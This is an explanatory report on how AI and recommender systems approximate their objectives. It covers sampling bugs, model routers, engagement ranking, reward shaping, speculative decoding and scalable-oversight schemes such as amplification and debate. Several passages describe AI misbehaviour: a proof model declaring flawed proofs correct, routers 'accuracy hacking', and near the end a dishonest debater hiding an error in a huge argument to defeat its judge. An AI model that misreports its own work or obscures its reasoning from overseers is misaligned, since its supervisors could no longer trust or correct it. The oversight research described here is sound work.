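In 2024, Jane Pan and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise essays in response to scores from a language model. The scores increasingly diverged from human judgements, although nobody had trained the writing model to raise them. The divergence depended partly on how much of the conversation the writing model and the scoring model shared.

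Self-grading can still help if it uses enough compute. In 2025, Eric Zhao and colleagues at Google had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many answers to each problem and check each answer several times. Using these checks to choose an answer solved more problems than taking the most common answer. Larger samples also made checking easier, because the model could compare answers that disagreed and look for the mistake where they diverged.

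DeepSeek's November 2025 report on DeepSeekMath-V2 describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. When the developers asked a model to write a proof and assess it at the same time, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found errors. They therefore trained a verifier first, then rewarded the proof writer both for good proofs and for assessing its own work accurately. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, using a large amount of computation at runtime. It generated many candidate proofs for each problem and checked each one many times, so the score used to choose among them also took considerable computation.

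## Approximations in systems that serve the public

Best-of-n chooses among finished answers, but a language model makes a smaller choice every time it produces a token. A company serving millions of people pays for each of these choices, so even a tiny saving per token matters. In August 2025, an attempt at such a saving went wrong at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Choosing the next token

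Claude draws each token at random according to its probability. Thousands of very unlikely tokens can together make up a noticeable share of the probability, and drawing one may produce nonsense. Top-p sampling avoids this by keeping only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes for their combined probability to reach a threshold. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical thresholds. If the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 4.5 per cent, a program with a threshold of 0.99 keeps those four and discards the rest, which share the remaining 0.5 per cent.

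The program has to sort tokens by probability to find the most probable ones. Each Claude model is too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits it across tens of chips or more, which leaves the probabilities on different chips. An exact sort requires the chips to coordinate, which used to slow the system down a lot on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may miss some.

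Felix Chern and colleagues at Google described this algorithm in 2022. In simplified form, it divides the tokens into bins, keeps the most probable token in each bin, and sorts only those. It always keeps the most probable token overall, but loses any other token that shares a bin with a more probable one. With 1,024 bins and tokens placed at random, the chance of losing the second most probable token is about 0.1 per cent, and the 40th about 3.7 per cent. The algorithm therefore mainly loses tokens that the program would rarely have drawn.

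A bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results, and it could then drop the most probable token. In the example above, dropping the token with a probability of 60 per cent would raise the probability of the next one from 25 to about 63 per cent.

Anthropic had seen a related symptom in December 2024, when its system occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the fault to rounding. The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. The 16-bit format rounds probabilities of 40.05 and 40.10 per cent to the same value, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct, so two parts of the program could identify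 different tokens as the most probable.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the rounding problem, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic withdrew the new code from Haiku on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September.

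Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests that this bug affected. Its postmortem reports that a separate bug, which sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents, affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final answer may then show no change. The bug also appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), and it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Two other bugs were causing different symptoms at the same time, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

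A more direct test would have compared the approximate operation with the exact one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck that there appeared to be no unit tests, which automatically check one small part of a program. The approximation should never lose the most probable token, so a unit test would only need to check that this token is still there. The test might still have missed a bug that depended on the surrounding operations, unless engineers ran it inside the live system.

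Anthropic used this proxy only to save computation. It knew exactly which calculation it wanted and could run it whenever it chose. During the investigation, its engineers discovered that the exact operation was no longer prohibitively slow and that the approximation had been saving much less than they thought, so they switched to the exact operation and accepted a minor loss of efficiency.

### Predicting which model a request needs

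A company can save far more by answering easy requests with a cheaper model. A program called a router reads each request and decides which model should answer it. To make the best choice every time, the company would have to run all its models and grade their answers, which would take more computation than always using the most expensive one. The router therefore has to predict how well each model would do. A common rule is to choose the model with the highest value of

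predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost,

where λ sets how much accuracy the company will give up to save money. Suppose a cheap model has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly and costs 0.1 cents, while an expensive one has an 85 per cent chance and costs 2 cents. The expensive model then buys 15 percentage points for 1.9 cents, so the router selects it only if the company is willing to pay a cent for each 7.9 points of accuracy.

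The idea of combining models in this way dates from around 2018, according to William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, quoted in Fortune (2025). How well routers work has depended heavily on whether the requests resemble their training data. *RouteLLM* (2024) describes routers trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. On one set of conversational questions, the best of them did much better than random choice. When the training data also included comparisons judged by GPT-4, they cut costs by up to 75 per cent compared with random choice. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, routers trained only on people's preferences did about as well as random choice, because most of the questions were unlike those in their training data. On another unfamiliar test, adding GPT-4's judgements helped, and the best router then needed 17 per cent fewer calls to the expensive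 model than random choice did.

Routing questions at random is a harder standard to beat than it may seem. If a cheap model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly at $5 per thousand, and an expensive one answers 80 per cent correctly at $65, sending a random quarter of questions to the expensive model gives 65 per cent at $20. A router at the same cost is therefore useful only if it gets more than 65 per cent right.

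By this standard, current commercial routers do poorly. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings, on 800 questions covering mathematics, coding, office work and other tasks. None did better than a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same cost, and the worst fell 10.5 percentage points short. No commercial router beat random choice among its own available models either, so the random router's better models can only partly explain the result, at most.

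### Why routers neglect the hardest questions

Wang and colleagues found at most a weak relation between how hard a question is and how strong a model the router sends it to. On a scale where 1 means that harder questions always go to stronger models and 0 means no relation, no commercial router scored above 0.20.

They trace this to the objective itself. In a standard model of test results, the gain from using the stronger model is

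σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d),

where d is the question's difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities of the strong and weak models, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. With abilities of 2 and 0, the gain is 46 percentage points for a question of difficulty 1. It is only 4 points at a difficulty of −3, where both models nearly always succeed, and also 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both nearly always fail. A router that maximises accuracy for a given cost should therefore send moderately hard questions to the strong model and leave the hardest to the weak one.

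The same objective favours using the strong model for questions with short answers. Every correct answer counts equally, but developers pay for each token, so the strong model is cheapest when it has little to write. Using it for the fifth of questions with the shortest expected answers gave 59.5 per cent accuracy. Using it for the hardest fifth gave 1.6 points more but cost about 67 times as much. Wang and colleagues call it "accuracy hacking" when a router improves its score by using the strong model where it is cheapest. In five of the 14 settings, commercial routers sent questions with longer answers to cheaper models, even though those questions tended to be harder.

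Whether this is a fault depends on what the company wants. If every correct answer is worth the same, it makes sense not to spend money on questions that both models will probably get wrong. But a user with a difficult legal problem may value a small improvement more than another user values a correct answer to a quiz question. A benchmark that counts correct answers doesn't measure this difference, so a router trained to do well on it can't take the difference into account.

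Wang and colleagues work for Fastino Labs, which proposes a router of its own, so they have an interest in finding fault with other routers. But they also report that their own router, which does send harder questions to the stronger model, was no more accurate than random choice at the same cost. With two well-chosen models, any router had little left to gain.

### OpenAI's router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. It based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

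These signals only partly reflect whether an answer is good. A user who notices a mistake may switch to the slower model, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch. Correctness is more informative, but OpenAI can measure it only for questions with known answers.

The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had failed for part of launch day and made the model seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that on 12 August the company let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". The Decoder pointed out in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* that this passed the complexity back to users whenever the router failed.

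*RouterArena* (2025), a public comparison of routers that also included GPT-5, ranked it seventh and attributed this to the small number of models it could choose from. But the comparison had only one of its six measures for GPT-5, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well GPT-5's router made decisions.

OpenAI also used the router for safety, at first sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an updated version of its fast model handled such conversations just as well, and began sending them to that model so that users would get help sooner. If OpenAI's evaluation was right, the model that needed less compute had become the better choice for these users.

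On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for people who used ChatGPT free of charge or through Go, its cheapest subscription. They now got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. There are three explanations for the change:

| Explanation | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More choice for users | OpenAI | Users could still select reasoning by hand |
| Lower costs | Gizmodo | The default became the cheapest model in the series |
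| More frequent use | WIRED's reporting | The router had reduced the number of daily users |

OpenAI gave the first explanation in its announcement, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gave the second. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) summarises the third, which comes from a WIRED report. The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent but had hurt the number of daily active users, apparently because people preferred quick answers to better ones.

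The explanations could all be true, and no published data show how much each one mattered. The first is the weakest, since OpenAI could have kept automatic switching as an option, as it did for subscribers on its more expensive plans. The third would mean that OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of how often people used ChatGPT than to the quality of its answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught users that a slower answer is often better. But people also want quick answers, and someone asking for a synonym gains nothing from waiting a minute.

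Subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI moved it to a menu of additional settings in March 2026. On 14 September it retired the feature for them too, except where ChatGPT switches models for safety. Users now choose how long the model should think. The system card had said OpenAI planned to combine the two models into one, and GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model released in November 2025, could already do a little extra reasoning on hard questions. The model may therefore now make part of the decision that the router used to make.

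A company would want a router because computing is expensive, and it trains the router on preferences and switching because good answers are hard to measure. How much quality to give up to save money or time is a commercial choice that neither of these facts determines. OpenAI could change that choice for free users in a single day without changing the technology.

### From millions of items to a few

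Recommender systems have used staged approximations for much longer. A video site may have millions of videos and a fraction of a second to fill a user's home page. If a detailed model took a millisecond to score each video, scoring ten million would take almost three hours. Scoring 500 would take half a second, or much less if several machines shared the work.

In 2016, Paul Covington and colleagues at Google described how YouTube recommended videos in two stages. The first network, the candidate generator, represented the user and each video as lists of numbers and narrowed millions of videos to the hundreds whose lists best matched the user's. A second network then ranked those videos using many more details about each one. The first stage could discard a video that the second would have ranked at the top, a search shortfall in this report's terms. The engineers used approximate methods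 to find the best matches and reported that the choice of method made little difference in live tests.

Twitter, now called X, published a description of its system for recommending posts in 2023. For each request, the system selected about 1,500 posts from hundreds of millions and scored them with a neural network of about 48 million parameters. A request took an average of 220 seconds of processor time, but the user waited less than 1.5 seconds because many processors worked in parallel. The system ran about five billion times a day, so scoring every post with the network was not feasible.

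Computing cost explains these stages, but it doesn't explain what the final stage is trying to maximise. YouTube's second network predicted viewing time. Its engineers had found that ranking videos by the chance of a click favoured misleading titles and pictures, since people clicked on such videos and then soon stopped watching. They trained the network to distinguish videos that users clicked on from those they ignored, and gave each click a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching. If a site shows a video N times and gets k clicks with viewing times T₁ to T_k, the odds that the network learns are

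(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_k) / (N − k).

A video's odds are the total seconds people watch it divided by the number of showings that get no click. When clicks are rare, this is close to the average viewing time per showing. Suppose one video gets 100 clicks from 1,000 showings, and viewers watch for 30 seconds. Its odds are 3,000/900, or about 3.3. Another video gets 40 clicks from 1,000 showings, and viewers watch for five minutes, so its odds are 12,000/960, or 12.5. The second video has higher odds because its total viewing time is longer, even though it gets fewer clicks.

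Viewing time is a better proxy than clicks for whether someone liked a video, but it is still only a proxy for lasting benefit. A person may watch for three hours and regret it the next day. The company records every second of viewing automatically, but it can learn about regret only through surveys, which most people don't answer. Changes in health, knowledge or friendships may take years to appear and have many other causes. The main obstacle here is measurement, so faster chips would not help the company find out whether its users were better off.

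The ranking formula Twitter published in 2023 combined several predictions about how a user would respond to a post. It gave the chance of a like a weight of 0.5 and the chance of a reply a weight of 13.5, and it subtracted 74 times the chance of negative feedback, such as asking to see fewer posts of that kind. A pleasant post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. An infuriating post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply would score 0.415. A 0.3 per cent chance of negative feedback would lower that score to 0.193, which still ranks above the pleasant post.

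### Engagement and stated preferences

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, tested whether people want what such a formula selects. The researchers compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in reverse chronological order, and asked the users about both. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

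Milli and colleagues also examined ranking by users' stated preferences instead. The result contained less anger and hostility, but it could also reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. Stated preferences are therefore another imperfect proxy, though users can consider a question calmly, whereas a reply to a post may be an angry reflex.

The audit measured reactions to individual posts, and two larger experiments looked for effects on people's attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change measurably. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the engagement ranking had been keeping some of it out.

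In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published a more targeted experiment with about 1,250 users of X. A browser extension used a language model to detect posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed for ten days. This shifted users' feelings about the opposing party by around two points on a 100-point scale. The two results need not conflict, because a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of its effects may cancel out. Neither experiment measured lasting benefit to the user, which is harder to define than polarisation.

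Commercial interests, as well as the difficulty of measurement, help explain why platforms rank posts by engagement. In November 2020, The New York Times reported that Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict their answers. When the company used the predictions to show fewer of the "bad" posts, people saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. Facebook then adopted a weaker version that did not reduce the number of visits. It could compute the predictions for every post, so giving them less weight was a commercial choice.

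## Methods that keep cheap computation close to the intended objective

Anthropic discovered how its approximation could go wrong only after users complained. For a few methods, computer scientists have proved in advance what will stay the same when a system computes less. These proofs hold only under conditions that a designer has to check, and they often guarantee less than a designer might hope.

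### Bonuses that cancel out

An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers often add a bonus for progress, called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows how this can go wrong for a bicycle that is a few moves from a goal worth 100 points. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move, and the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. It then gains 2 points by moving forwards and loses 1 by moving back, so it can gain points forever by going back and forth. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

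Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. A move forwards still earns 2 points, but a move back now costs 4. Going forwards and back therefore loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added a bonus.

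The bonuses cancel because the potential of each state along the way enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends at s₃ and the designer has set the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount. If the final potentials were not zero, an agent could gain a lasting bonus by ending in a state with high potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the final potential must also be zero when a trainer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

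Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is certain to preserve the best policy if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards.

### A learner that never reaches the best policy

The guarantee covers every policy, not just the best one. Klassen notes that shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every policy that starts in s. A policy that scores 5 points below the best under the shaped reward therefore also scores 5 points below it under the original reward, so the proxy shortfall is zero. The search shortfall can still grow or shrink, because the bonuses affect which policy the learner finds.

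This is easiest to see in a planner that looks only T steps ahead. It doesn't reach the end of the episode, so the last potential stays in the sum, and the planner in effect maximises

(discounted rewards over the next T steps) + γ^T Φ(s_T).

The potential then does the same job as a chess program's evaluation function. If the potential equals the true value of every state, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best action. If it is based on the straight-line distance to a goal behind a wall, a short search may lead the agent to the wall and keep it there.

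Learners that don't plan have a similar difficulty. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. Good estimates save time, but the learner has to correct bad ones through experience. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

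Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects on a grid of nine squares by nine. The agent had to find the only gap in a line of lava, and it could see only the squares near it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, which is easy to compute. The other used the length of the shortest safe path, which requires a map and a search. The researchers trained ten agents in each condition:

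| Potential | Average success rate over training | Early training episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line distance | 45% | 53.3% |
| Shortest path | 84% | 28.9% |

The potential that took more work to compute helped a lot. The easier straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and agents trained with it died more than twice as often early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted more early deaths from the formula. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be zero, and stepping into it from there earns a bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. The discounted bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned this.

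On an easier grid without lava, where the agent had a smaller field of view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all ten agents without shaping learned it. The researchers tested one explanation, but it was insufficient, and the cause remains unknown. These are small tasks with a single learning algorithm, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The results still show that a bonus that preserves the best policy can make the agent less likely to find it.

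Shaping also doesn't make the original reward easier to evaluate. The agent still needs that reward, so a bonus can't replace the afternoon's inspection of a cleaned office. If the original reward is itself a proxy, shaping preserves its faults.

### Drafts with an exact check

Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by having a smaller model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed it independently. A large model normally runs once for every token, and much of that time goes to moving its parameters from memory to the processor. Checking several predicted tokens together requires moving the parameters only once, so it takes about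 as long as producing one token.

Let q(x) be the small model's probability for token x, and p(x) the large model's. The program draws a token from the small model and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). This favours tokens that the small model proposes too rarely.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The small model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the large model 0.6 and 0.4. The small model proposes the first token too often, so the program accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. It always accepts the second. The program rejects a draft 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent of the time, and it then always outputs the second token. The final probabilities are

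first token: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6,
second token: 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

These are exactly the large model's probabilities. The same holds for any number of tokens and any small model, so a poor small model makes the program slower but doesn't change what it is likely to write. Leviathan and colleagues calculated that even using a simple table of word pairs as the small model would make a translation model about 1.25 times as fast.

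The gain in speed depends on α, the average share of drafts that the program accepts, which is 0.8 in the example. If α is the same at every step and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, each run of the large model produces on average

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 5, this is about 3.7. If the small model takes 5 per cent as long per run as the large one, the program as a whole is about three times as fast.

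Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using a 4-billion-parameter draft model. The average time per token fell from 14.1 milliseconds to 7.5 for news summaries and 5.7 for computer code. Chinchilla solved 45.1 per cent of coding problems without the method and 47.0 per cent with it. The difference is probably due to chance, since both sets of answers come from the same distribution apart from rounding.

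### What an exact check requires

The proof assumes that the program makes its random choices correctly. *AutoAssumption* (2026) lists the conditions, one of which is that the decision to accept a token must be independent of the draw that produced it. Suppose a program instead uses one random number between 0 and 1 for both steps. It drafts the first token if the number is below 0.8 and accepts it if the number is below 0.75. The first token then appears 75 per cent of the time instead of the intended 60, even though every formula is right.

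Developers can also deliberately relax the check to gain speed. If they divide the ratio p(x)/q(x) by 0.9, the program accepts the first token 83 per cent of the time instead of 75, and the final probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives a formula for the resulting distribution, so developers can calculate the executed objective before running the program, which nobody could do for Anthropic's faulty approximation.

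Speculative decoding saves time but increases the amount of calculation. With α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens at a time, the large model does about 63 per cent more calculation per output token than it would alone, because it also evaluates drafted tokens that the program then discards. A server that is already using all of its processing power may therefore gain little.

A more basic limitation is that few objectives can be checked this quickly. A large language model can score five tokens in about the time it takes to write one, but inspecting an office takes an afternoon even if a robot has already predicted the result. The check also compares the drafts only with the large model's probabilities, so if the large model tends to write something false, the faster program will write it just as often.

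### The best program for a given machine

Sometimes no exact check is affordable, and the designer has to accept that the system will fall short of the best option. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard for this situation. They observe that a chess program may be certain to find the right move and yet take 10⁵⁰ times too long, in which case it loses on time. They therefore compare whole programs instead of single moves. The best program for a machine M is

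l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M,

where V is the average value, by the designer's objective, of what happens when M runs the program l in the environments E. A program that meets this standard has bounded optimality, which means that no other program on the same machine does better in the same environments.

The best program a machine can run doesn't have to contain the designer's objective. "Nearest stop next" might be the best rule for a dispatcher with a very slow computer, just as the simulated bird with limited look-ahead ate more worms when it pursued a goal its designer didn't share. By this standard, the courier's 20 lost minutes are a fault only if the machine could have run a program that avoided them.

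Russell and Subramanian work out the best programs for tasks such as sorting mail, where a machine has to read each address before the next letter arrives. In a simple example, the machine has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it always has 8 seconds, it should use the slowest method, which is also the most accurate. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds, the slowest method is no longer the best program, because it finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time and earns 0.21 on average, while the 5-second method finishes half the time and earns 0.25.

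Running the 2-second method and then the 5-second method also earns 0.25 on average, and it has an answer ready after 2 seconds. This is a basic anytime algorithm, which keeps its best answer so far and can return it whenever time runs out. Chess programs do this when they search one move ahead, then two, and so on until they have to play. But an anytime algorithm uses its computed score to select the best answer, so if that score is a poor proxy, more time can make the answer worse, as it did for beam search in translation.

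The definition guarantees that a best program exists, but not that anyone can find it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and comparing any two requires estimating how well each does by the designer's objective. A program is also optimal only for the environments and machine in the formula, so it may no longer be optimal after the owner buys a faster computer.

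### Choosing what to compute

A program can also decide while it runs which calculations are worth making, which is called metareasoning. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach, which treats each calculation as an action and chooses it for its expected benefit, so a calculation that cannot change the decision has no benefit.

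Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that can dig for metal at one of three sites. Gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2. The chance of finding gold at the first site is one in eight, and the chances of finding silver at the second and copper at the third are each one in two. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average.

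Suppose the robot has 5 units of time, which is not enough to test every site. Testing for silver takes 3 units and testing for copper takes 2, and both tests are always right. Testing for gold also takes 2 units but is sometimes wrong. The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should use the remaining time to test for gold, since only gold would be better. Otherwise, it should test for copper. This plan raises the average value from 1.5 to about 2.28.

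A person can work out the plan for three sites by hand, but Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem of choosing which options to evaluate is NP-hard, even if each option needs at most one simple test. A related problem, in which the agent chooses tests to find out what state the world is in, is PSPACE-hard. So a designer who uses metareasoning to avoid an intractable calculation may find that the metareasoning is intractable too.

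Dividing computation time in the best way can be hard even without uncertainty, and is NP-complete in general. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has five hours to improve the routes of its delivery trucks in three cities and knows exactly how much money each hour of computation would save in each city. The most it can save is 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4 units. A planner that always picks the city with the best return over the next hour might never start on the third.

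Some cases of this hard problem are easier. If each extra hour spent on a city saves less than the one before, a polynomial-time method finds the best division. The company could also allocate its five hours in whole minutes, 300 in all, and a standard method would then need at most about 3 × 300² = 270,000 comparisons. A rough division may also be good enough.

People often avoid the problem by learning a method once and using it many times. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which a computer can solve in at most 20 moves using a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. By the standard of bounded optimality, the longer solution may be better for a human brain.

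### Building a slow judgement from quick ones

All these methods require somebody who can evaluate the objective at least occasionally. An expert may need months to carefully judge even one long scientific argument or large computer program. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described in a 2018 paper, is meant to build such a judgement from smaller ones. A person splits a hard question into easier questions, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person uses the improved model to answer harder questions.

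If every question splits into ten, four times over, there are 10,000 questions at the lowest level. No person could combine that many answers for every request, but with a trained model at each level, the person combines only ten at a time. In the 2018 experiments, models learned tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network, without an outside source of correct answers to the complete problems.

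The training step, known as distillation, reintroduces a proxy because the fast model predicts the answer that the slow combination of person and models would have given. Its errors can accumulate from one round to the next. Suppose an answer is right only if all ten of its parts are right, the model gets each part right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The answer is then right 90 per cent of the time. If the next round combines ten such answers and nobody catches the errors, the result is right 37 per cent of the time. Amplification therefore needs people or models that detect inconsistent answers, or questions whose answers don't depend on every part.

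Christiano discussed the compute needed for amplification in a forum post, *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Amplification doesn't maximise a single fixed objective, so developers may have to train a series of models. If each model is twice as large as the one that helps to supervise it, training the series takes only about twice as much compute as training the last model, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Alternatively, developers can train one model continuously and use its current version to help score the next. About half of the training might then go to the tasks that users want and half to the smaller questions that arise in evaluation. The researcher Wei Dai asked how developers would know that an update hadn't made the model worse at evaluation. Christiano replied that updates sometimes would make it worse, and that training could only improve a weighted combination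 of performance on users' tasks and on evaluation.

### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a simpler model decides which one wins. The developers reward the winner, hoping that lies are easier to expose than to defend, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

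Complexity theory provides a formal version of this hope. A judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can decide any question in NP with the help of one adviser who presents a proof, because the judge only has to check it. With two opposing debaters who both play optimally, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class.

To see why a second debater helps so much, suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a 40-move game with two possible moves at each turn. There are about a trillion ways to play such a game. Even if someone gives the judge a complete strategy for the first player, the judge has to check it against about a million sequences of replies. In a debate, the judge watches a single game, in which the debater who says yes plays first against the debater who says no. If the first player can force a win, the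 debater who says yes will win whatever the other does. If not, the other debater can always prevent it, so the result answers the question. Theorists can turn every problem in PSPACE into a game of this kind.

The claim depends on optimal play. The judge has little to do because the debaters have already found the best moves, and finding them could take exponential time. Ordinary training falls far short of optimal play in hard games. In his 2019 post, Christiano imagined a box that instantly finds the input that maximizes any given function, which would be enough to solve problems in NP. He wrote that even with such a box, it was not clear how to carry out amplification or debate efficiently, because they correspond to harder problems.

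### Flaws too well hidden to find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, a serious objection that had emerged from experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can present an argument with a huge number of plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but still be unable to find the wrong step.

Suppose the argument has a million steps and one of them contains an error. If the honest debater can always tell which half contains the error, it can direct the judge to that half, then to half of what remains, until after 20 rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. If it can't tell the halves apart, it has to guess, and it will find the flawed step only about once in a million attempts. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule this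 out, because it assumes optimal debaters, who would always find the error, and a real debater may not.

A judge could refuse to accept arguments when neither side can locate an error. This would make debate safer but useful for fewer questions, because it would also exclude many true conclusions that rest on long arguments.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2023, called doubly-efficient debate. It applies when people could in principle answer the question by following an explicit procedure, some steps of which may require human judgement. The honest debater carries out the procedure and keeps a record. When the opponent presents a false record with a million steps, the honest debater can compare the two and find where they diverge. The honest debater needs only about as much computation as the procedure, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially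 more, and the judge needs to consult a person about only a few steps. But a model may reach its conclusions through intuitions from training that nobody can write out as a procedure of manageable length.

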